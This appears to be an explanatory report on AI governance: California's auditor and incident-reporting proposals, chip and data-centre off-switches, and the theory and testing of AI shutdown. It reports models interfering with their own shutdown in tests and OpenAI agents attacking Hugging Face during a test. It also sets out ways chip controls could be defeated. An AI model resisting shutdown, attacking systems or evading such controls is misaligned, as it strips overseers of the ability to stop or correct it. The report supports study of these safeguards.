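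Fees also give auditors a reason to soften their findings. An auditing firm that earns $4 million of its $10 million income from one developer risks losing 40% of its income if it reports that the developer's flagship model can evade shutdown. The firm can keep the contract without lying by describing the result as "preliminary" and recommending more testing, which the developer will also pay for.

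The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says it is encouraging that the report lets the legislature decide who selects and pays the auditors. But the report also proposes a surcharge on companies' audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, which suggests that companies would pay the auditors.

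There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to about half of a group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had second teams repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those hired by the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

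The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assigning auditors would achieve on its own. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also much easier than checking whether an evaluator looked hard enough for a hidden ability in an AI model. Still, California could copy most of the design. Developers could pay into a state fund, the state could assign the auditor, and a second auditor could repeat a sample of the tests. If lawmakers let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, the threat of losing a licence would have to be the main deterrent to lenient audits, and regulators would first have to notice the leniency.

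### Reporting within 48 hours

The report proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from fifteen days to 48 hours, and Al Bayan mentions 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. Fifteen days is too long if officials have to decide whether to halt something still happening. But a company often knows very little after two days, so its first report would need to be short, with a fuller one to follow.

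As enacted, SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a model that deceives its developer only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack at all. The November recommendations would widen the range of incidents that companies must report, which would probably achieve more than shortening the deadline from fifteen days to two. They would also extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who may know about an incident that the company has decided it need not report.

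New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban and followed SB 53 much more closely. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Under the California and New York laws alone, a developer could have to report the same accident separately to each state, with different deadlines and definitions.

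### What approval before release would add

Unless somebody has the power to act on an audit's findings, the developer can release the model anyway. Pre-release approval requires the developer to wait for permission.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would do part of this. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its system, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did.

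As introduced, however, the bill sets no standard that a system must meet to pass. The department would tell the developer how likely the system was to cause harm, but the bill does not expressly let the department refuse a system that did badly. The bill would make testing compulsory, and an approval requirement could follow, because the department would also have to propose a permanent system of federal oversight within about a year.

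A government with the power to refuse approval could block a dangerous model before its release, which an audit alone could not do. If government testers found that a model gave a novice workable instructions for making a pathogen, the public would never get the model. An auditor might find the same thing just as early, but the state would then have to issue an order before the launch to stop it. The difference matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, because no later order can recall them. It matters much less under California's plan, in which auditors work inside the company during training and, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project describes the report, the state can require corrective action.

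An approval requirement would also miss some of the incidents that revived interest in these laws. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before one of the models involved had been released to the public. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies when a developer gives people access to a system outside its own custody, so a company could run the same test while it waited for approval. An embedded auditor could at least have asked whether the agents could reach the internet. It is also unclear whether officials would have refused to approve Anthropic's Fable 5, since, according to Anthropic, government researchers tested its original safeguards and thought them extremely strong.

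The delay is hard to estimate because the bill does not limit how long the tests may take. Other proposals suggest a range. Under President Trump's June 2026 order, companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has outlined legislation that could make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

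If a company finishes a model every four months and each one waits thirty days for approval, its customers get every model a month late but still get three a year, because work on the next one continues during the wait. Amodei's wait, by contrast, would slow development. If all the work on the next model depended on using the previous one, a 90-day wait would stretch a four-month cycle to about seven months. Most companies could do part of the work without it, so the real effect would be smaller.

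Requiring approval can also delay safety fixes. After researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a replacement classifier in less than three weeks. If every change to a model needed a new thirty-day review, users would have either the faulty version or no model at all during that month. An approval law would need a faster process for safety fixes, and officials would have to stop companies from labeling ordinary upgrades as fixes.

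### Responses, and the bills so far

Anthropic has welcomed California's report. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see progress on independent evaluation. Cuéllar also helped lead the state's 2025 report. That is not improper, and few people know the subject as well, but it shows that California must draw both its advisers and its auditors from a small group. Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than the state on one point, because it would let the government block models that independent tests show to be unsafe. It also calls for evaluators to have "employee-like access" to the companies.

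OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes a more general position, supporting independent assessments and pre-release testing by public institutions within "harmonized frameworks". A company can support these measures and still oppose a separate Californian regime.

The comments that the governor's office published on the report are, unsurprisingly, almost all favourable. Bullock's is among the more informative, because he had expected the kill-switch section to be "kind of silly" but found useful advice in it on how emergency powers should work. Andrew Freedman welcomed the report as an endorsement of independent verifiers. His organisation, Fathom, sponsored the bill that created the framework for them.

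Some critics want much more. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, responded to Amodei's outline by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". His objection would also apply to California's plan, since both proposals would let companies keep building stronger models if somebody checks them. Other people worry more about harm that AI is already doing. The report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or the safety of children. Its co-authors reply that having qualified auditors in place would make it easier to test for those harms later. That may be true of discrimination, which an auditor can measure in a model's decisions, but it is hard to see what an auditor could do about job losses.

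Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January 2027, called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to move quickly to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. His campaign platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, offers industry a say in the rules but promises not to let industry capture them. The choice of who appoints and pays the auditors will be an early test of that promise.

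Newsom wanted lawmakers to act before he left office. In late November he said that waiting for the new administration would delay action by five or six months, as KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reported. He was prepared to call a special session, in which a law could take effect sooner, but according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026), he wanted legislative leaders to agree first. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reported that Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thought a December session was unlikely.

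As of early December there was no bill to vote on, because all pending bills lapsed when the old session ended on 30 November. Lawmakers can introduce new ones from 7 December, when the new Legislature meets for about two hours before recessing until the day Becerra takes office. Newsom said four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development and Senator Jerry McNerney one on safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom also planned another executive order for the week of 7 December so that agencies could begin administrative work before the bills pass. That might save some months, but only a statute can give the state the power to halt a model.

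## Off-switches in chips and data centres

Shutdown orders to developers, or to the cloud providers that California's plan would also involve, cannot recall stolen or published weights. Every copy still has to run on a chip, so some researchers want to put the off-switch in the chips.

### Why copied models are out of reach

Copies are also hard to trace. Users can remove or forge the data showing where an open-weight model came from (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), and a thief has even more reason to hide the origin of a stolen model.

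How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag at about three months, down from its estimate of about a year in late 2024. The newer estimate is more than a year old, so the lag may well be different now.

Suppose a government permanently withdraws a closed model on the day of its release because it is too good at writing cyberweapons. If open models lag closed ones by three months, anyone could download an equally capable model that much later. The order would only delay access to the capability, but the delay would be useful because it would give hospitals and power companies time to repair their software.

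Chips are easier to govern than weights because they are expensive physical objects that come from very few places. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make the most advanced chips in 2023. A government that can influence those factories can insist on changes to the chips. Such changes do little to control small models, which people can run on an ordinary laptop.

### How a chip could switch itself off

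The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would build thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block would perform some simple but essential job, such as routing data left or right, and would stop doing it without recent permission. The process has five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the chip can do no useful work.
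2. The block generates a nonce, a random number intended for one use only. The chip's owner passes it to an outside body, the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid for that nonce alone, and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in its circuitry. If the signature is genuine, the allowance goes up.
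5. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls until a new licence arrives.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. He chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and disconnected from the internet. A smuggled chip would stop by itself when its allowance ran out.

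The nonce prevents owners from reusing an old licence. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, used two licences per block every day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matched any earlier one would still be about one in 10²⁵. The large number of blocks protects against tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. The blocks would also take up little room, since 10,000 of them at 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

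The switch would be slow, however, because an authoriser can stop a chip only by withholding its next licence, and the chip runs until it has used up the current one. If each licence covers a day's work, a rogue agent could have most of a day left to break into other companies' servers. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but would make every data centre more dependent on its connection to the authoriser. Petrie suggests longer licences, lasting days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection.

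Even a long licence does not help after a power cut, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip restarts. If a storm knocks out both the electricity and the network, a hospital's data centre could regain power before the network returns and have no working chips. Petrie's backup plans include satellite links and delivering the licences on storage devices.

The switch would also stop everything on the chip, not just a particular model. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular model weights. That would be far more useful against a stolen model, because the authoriser could decline to approve it. However, a university that slightly retrained an approved model would presumably need approval again.

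### What exists and what needs new chips

Nobody has built Petrie's switch. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI through hardware by how ready they are for use, and the stronger controls are generally the least ready.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, suspending cloud accounts, export controls, inspections of data centres |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
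| Plausible but without working prototypes | Off-switches in chips, tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

Ansari cites an estimate that hardware controls of the third kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and about another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, chip off-switches would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, anyone who wanted to avoid the switch could use an older chip. Ansari warns that chip-making may be less concentrated by then, since China is investing heavily in its own industry. Developers are also learning to spread training over ordinary internet connections, which makes the training harder to find.

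A weaker version could be ready sooner. Researchers at RAND have described "offline licensing", in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Petrie has proposed a version that uses the security hardware already in chips. He accepts that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it, because it has a few points of failure.

Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add protection against attacks such as voltage glitching, which disturbs the power supply to make a circuit skip a check. Petrie answers that one successful glitch is of little use against thousands of separate blocks. Both may be right, because a flaw shared by every block would be much more serious than a flaw in one. Ansari thinks the switch need not be perfect, as long as breaking it costs a company more than obeying it and a government that tampers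 with its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check is more modest than an off-switch. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away.

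A slow reply shows much less about where the chip is. It may be in Shanghai, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur on a bad connection, so somebody has to go and look. The check also does not stop the chip from working unless its maker adds "region locking", which disables a chip if its location can't be verified.

Experts disagree about how ready location tracking is. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years, and notes that the H100 already has a secure area that could sign the replies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives location tracking through secure hardware its lowest rating for readiness. These assessments probably differ largely because they assume different opponents. Software is enough to catch a reseller who ships chips to the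 wrong country, but perhaps not a state laboratory that can open a chip and extract its key.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have ended up in countries such as China. The bill is aimed at smuggling and does not require a kill switch.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but reports have differed on whether the bill requires tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional press release, described location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that the committee had chosen a light approach that makes neither tracking technology nor remote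 shutdown compulsory. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), largely explains the difference. Chips must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for diversion, but periodic on-site audits count as one. So exporters would have to verify where their chips are, and the Commerce Department would decide how.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that the department would have a year to impose the requirement. Surprise matters because a company that had illegally resold 500 chips could borrow replacements for the day if it knew the audit date, although checking serial numbers would make that harder.

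The final version of the bill would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

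The chip industry has opposed the bill on practical grounds. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment. On 30 November it announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips' location for US government audits, which supports Foster's account.

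None of this would help much against a copied model. The bill covers chips that go abroad, so a thief could run stolen weights in Texas without coming under it, and an accurate location check would show only that the chip was where it should be. The bill would help human control mainly by starting a record of where the chips are, which any later off-switch would need. It would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, and foreign buyers might reasonably wonder whether that study will lead to more controls.

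### Nvidia's objections and China's questions

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chip tracking, and claims by American experts that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoors. In the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it.

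Five days after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published the company's case under the title "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in switch would help hackers and hostile states, because one flaw in it could affect chips everywhere, including those in medical scanners. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and could unlock. Researchers found flaws in it, and customers didn't trust it. Reber also rejected the comparison with a phone that can be found or wiped remotely, because the phone's owner controls those features.

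Most of Nvidia's argument is sound, although the company had billions of dollars in sales at stake. It applies fully to a secret switch, but less to an open design like Petrie's. His main security blocks contain no secret, so taking one chip apart would not reveal how to unlock the rest. However, someone who stole the authoriser's key could issue unlimited licences, and the authoriser could not easily replace the key on chips already in use, because the matching public key is part of the circuit. Someone who destroyed every copy of the authoriser's key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches, which would limit the damage. An ordinary bug in a security block could also stop chips that nobody meant to stop.

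Reber's objections are much weaker against a location check that can't disable anything. A hacker who broke into such a system would learn where some chips are, which is a privacy problem but wouldn't shut down a hospital.

The H20 episode is weak evidence that a switch would drive customers away, because the Chinese government had its own reasons to favour Chinese chips and might have discouraged purchases anyway. But it shows that rivals can use even a proposed switch against American products. Nvidia already tells investors to expect no revenue from China, so the sales it has most to lose are in other countries. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers the argument that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. These firms have some reason for concern, because in June 2026 the US government cut off every foreigner from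 two Anthropic models in one evening. With licensed chips, it could do the same to a foreign country's own data centres.

### Who would hold the keys

According to Ansari, the main obstacle to remote shutdown is that many states will not accept the leverage another government would gain from being able to disable their computers. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants with the consent of the states concerned but can't remotely turn off their reactors.

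Advocates reply that no single party needs to hold the key. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. He would require several independent parties to act together to use the keys. In related work, he and his colleagues propose that all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments approve the operating licences.

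Splitting the key protects well against theft but can make coercion easier. The chips run only while enough parties keep signing, so refusing to sign is a way to stop them. With five governments, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must steal | Governments that can stop the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | All 5 together |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any 3 |
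| 5 of 5 | 5 | Any 1 |

Requiring unanimity would be the worst choice for a country that fears coercion, because it would give each of the other four members a veto over its computers. A majority rule is much better, provided that no three members are close allies. An importer might still prefer chips with no switch at all. Ansari classifies this kind of shared control as speculative, and one open question is what happens when a government doesn't answer.

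Advocates also propose open verification, so that buyers need not take an American company's word for what is in the chip. Ansari reports proposals to build the security processor from published designs that anyone can check. A published design does not prove that the factory followed it, so Petrie would also take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. These checks answer Reber's complaint about secret backdoors fairly well, but they don't reassure a buyer who objects to who controls the switch.

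### Britain's data-centre amendment

A government can also stop a data centre without new chips, by cutting the power or ordering the operator to shut down the servers. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a legal basis for this in amendment NC12 to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the amendment. According to the group's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, it would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. Passing the amendment would not have created these powers immediately, since ministers would still have had to write the regulations.

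Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a proposal that would require data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give operators as much notice as possible, and they could challenge a shutdown decision in the High Court. The proposal covers restarting in more detail than most, requiring operators to take steps to prevent a repeat and start monitoring for incidents before they resume.

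Eleven MPs supported Sobel's amendment, but the government did not endorse it. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), and it went to the House of Lords the next day (MLex, *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a kill switch in the Lords, which suggests that the Commons had not added Sobel's. The government rejected the Lords amendment. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, its reasons were that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

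The government is right about models on foreign servers, but its reply does not deal with a dangerous system running in a British data centre. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, had that case in mind when he said that Britain is not sovereign over AI if it can't pull the plug on its own soil. The stronger objection, made in TechRadar by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, is that a broad shutdown would halt a great deal of harmless work, because large organisations run thousands of connected models and services. Sobel's text partly meets this objection by allowing ministers to target one AI system. However, an operator may not know which of its customers' servers is running that system, and regular exercises would be a good way to find out.

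In October the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such a power could supply evidence for a shutdown but would not allow the government to order one.

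### A plan for a global halt

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers advanced AI a serious threat to human survival. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and off-switches are a small part of their plan. They list 35 measures, from tracking chip shipments to protecting whistleblowers, and rate 15 as technically ready, 12 as needing significant work and 8 as lacking a working prototype. By their assessment, Sobel's approach could start now because data-centre controls are technically ready, but Petrie's could not because controls built into the chip still lack a working prototype.

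One of their plans assumes that governments will act only after a disaster. Authorities would first shut down the systems causing the emergency. They would then monitor AI computing worldwide, strictly limit the amount available for training, ban some lines of research and restrict the release of the most capable models. Another of their plans would stop the production of new AI chips altogether. They favour this plan partly because chip factories are huge and fragile, so rival states could easily check that they were idle.

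Monitoring on this scale would require an agreement that does not exist. At a minimum, the United States and China would have to declare their large data centres, admit inspectors and accept the same limits on training, and the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment would have to cooperate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by Barnett and Scher, asks whether a body like the IAEA should control an international off-switch, and how to protect the switch from hackers and from an AI system that might use it to shut down other systems. Barnett and colleagues say that a chip moratorium could, as a last resort, begin with one country acting alone. That country would have to be able to stop other countries' chip factories, and doing so could easily start the kind of conflict the plan is meant to avoid.

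They acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government power and delay some of the benefits of technology, but argue that waiting would lead to harsher measures later. This is plausible for open-weight models, since a government that does not restrict a release may later have to monitor personal computers. But a ban on release would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool because of a danger that testers may have overestimated, and it would have to apply in every country with a capable developer.

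Barnett and colleagues think a rogue system would be fairly straightforward to shut down if it were confined to a few data centres, but they are not sure anyone could do so if it had spread to personal computers. Their options for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either could do as much damage as the system itself, which is a strong reason to decide what to do about dangerous model weights before anyone publishes them.

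## Whether an AI system will let itself be switched off

A switch built into a chip is meant to work regardless of what the chip's software is doing, but a stop command sent to an AI agent may work only if the agent obeys it. A capable agent could have reason to disobey even if it has no desire to survive.

Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch coffee. The robot rates each plan by how likely it is to end with coffee on the desk, so it gives a low rating to any plan where somebody switches it off on the way. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the robot can make being switched off less likely, a plan that includes this step gets a higher rating. Saying that such a machine "prefers" to stay on can simply mean that it gives higher ratings to plans that keep it on.

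The same reasoning applies to many other goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2021, arguing that shutdown closes off a machine's options and that most possible goals therefore favour avoiding it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what holds for most possible goals reveals little about how a particular machine will behave. Developers don't choose goals at random. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a system may have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. The coffee argument is a good reason to check how a system responds to shutdown, but not a way to predict the result.

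### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would leave its switch alone. They imagined a robot whose only aim is to benefit the person it works for. It has thought of something to do but is unsure how much good that would do her. Call the benefit U, which is negative if the action would harm her. The robot moves first and has three choices:

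- Act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. The result is U.
- Switch itself off. The result is 0.
- Tell her the plan and wait. She either lets it go ahead, for a result of U, or switches the robot off, for a result of 0.

E[U] is the probability-weighted average of U. Without her help, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching off, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). If she knows U and chooses sensibly, she allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it harming.

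Suppose the action's value to the human, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits for her decision, the expected value is 6, because she blocks the action in the bad case. A robot that disabled its off switch would therefore reduce the expected value, by its own standard, from 6 to 2.

The advantage shrinks if she makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly a fixed share of the time, whether the action is good or bad. The table compares the robot above with one that is 95% sure its action is good.

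| | Robot 60% sure | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 2 | 9 |
| Waiting, if she never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waiting, if she errs 5% of the time | 5.5 | 9 |
| Waiting, if she errs 20% of the time | 4 | 7.5 |
| Waiting, if she errs 40% of the time | 2 | 5.5 |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait for her decision only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting even if she never errs, and loses if she sometimes does. Sometimes a robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off-switch. But a machine that is certain and mistaken would use the same reasoning to deny an adult the switch.

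Designers can't solve the shutdown problem by making machines doubt everything, because a household robot that asked before every step would be safe but almost useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value from such doubt grows faster when the machine has more options to choose from. They also note that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about how much its action is worth to that person. With other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

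The original analysis of human error assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of belief and error. This solution still assumes that the machine calculates what would benefit a person. Today's language models do not explicitly do this, so the game is more useful as a design goal than as a forecast of how they will behave.

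### Learning from interruptions

A machine can also learn from experience to avoid being interrupted. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for each box it moves, and an attendant often stops it in the loading bay because lorries reverse there. The robot earns fewer points in the bay, so it may learn to avoid the bay or the attendant.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, showed that some learning methods avoid this problem. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the machine will make the best available choice afterwards, so being stopped does not count against the loading bay. A related method, Sarsa, uses the machine's actual next action, so interruptions do distort its estimates, but a small change corrects this. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that even an ideal learner with unlimited computing power can be made safely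 interruptible if its environment is deterministic and computable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, roughly describes the remedy as updating the machine after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

The results hold only within limits on how often people interrupt the machine, and they cover only what it learns from being interrupted. A language model that has never been interrupted might still work out, from reading thousands of pages about off-switches, that shutdown would end its task.

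### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) poses the problem of designing a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict.

His first theorem says that a machine that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The theorem rests on six assumptions, most of which look harmless. It assumes that the machine's ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available, and that if the machine ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. It also assumes that the machine prefers better odds of a better result, does not mind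 if probability shifts between results it values equally, and thinks at least one step ahead. Finally, it assumes that the machine has no preference for or against tampering with the button for its own sake.

A machine with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful machine will usually have one. The theorem keeps the first two assumptions and adds "completeness", which means that the machine either prefers one of any two outcomes or ranks them equal. Suppose a machine looks for facts and can find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways, and the machine can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. It will therefore have a preference in at least 30, and tampering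 with the button will often be a way to get the run it prefers.

The third theorem shows that the more patient a machine is, the more it will give up now to avoid being shut down later. Suppose a machine would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and values an idle day exactly as much as being off. It will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. Making the machine lose output when it tampers with the button is therefore not enough, because people want patient machines for long projects. Besides completeness and the two assumptions about ranking, this theorem assumes that the machine cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it shuts down.

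Developers could train a machine to dislike tampering, which would violate the last assumption of the first theorem. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because the machine might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering its trainers thought of, or its aversion might give way when the gain is large enough. Developers could also adjust the machine's rewards so that it is indifferent to shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a simple version of this is brittle, because the machine will avoid the button if doing so brings even a slight benefit, perhaps because the button's parts are useful for something else.

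Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem describes a machine that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to dropping it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can likewise change what a machine prefers, because it is evidence that carrying on would do harm. As in the off-switch game, this works if the machine cares about harm to people and trusts the person asking. Thorstad thinks a machine that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that would ignore an urgent warning and cause an existential catastrophe. He is probably right, but a regulator also has to worry about much smaller disasters.

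Thornley's own remedy is to drop completeness. The machine would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between a shorter run and a longer one, so it would have no reason to prolong its operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained simple agents to behave almost exactly like this in small grid-shaped worlds where they collect coins. Thorstad objects that this design makes agents less effective. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, an ordinary agent goes for the ten, while one of Thornley's chooses between the two lengths at random and averages 5.5. A delivery robot designed this way might not recharge its battery. That loss of performance may be reasonable for a system that could do serious damage, but a company making delivery robots would be reluctant to accept it.

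### What models do in tests

Some recent models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Because the models also had a task to finish, researchers disagree about whether the interference shows self-preservation or only confusion about conflicting instructions.

The evidence for confusion is fairly good. Thorstad reviews what he considers the most comprehensive study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, and finds that once the instructions told the models to accept shutdown, the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen. A team at Google DeepMind then removed the behaviour from three leading models by making the instructions clearer. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which would be surprising if they were trying to survive. However, the coffee argument does not depend on a wish to survive. A model that carries on because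 it puts the task first has still failed to stop when told to, and people do not always give clear orders in an emergency.

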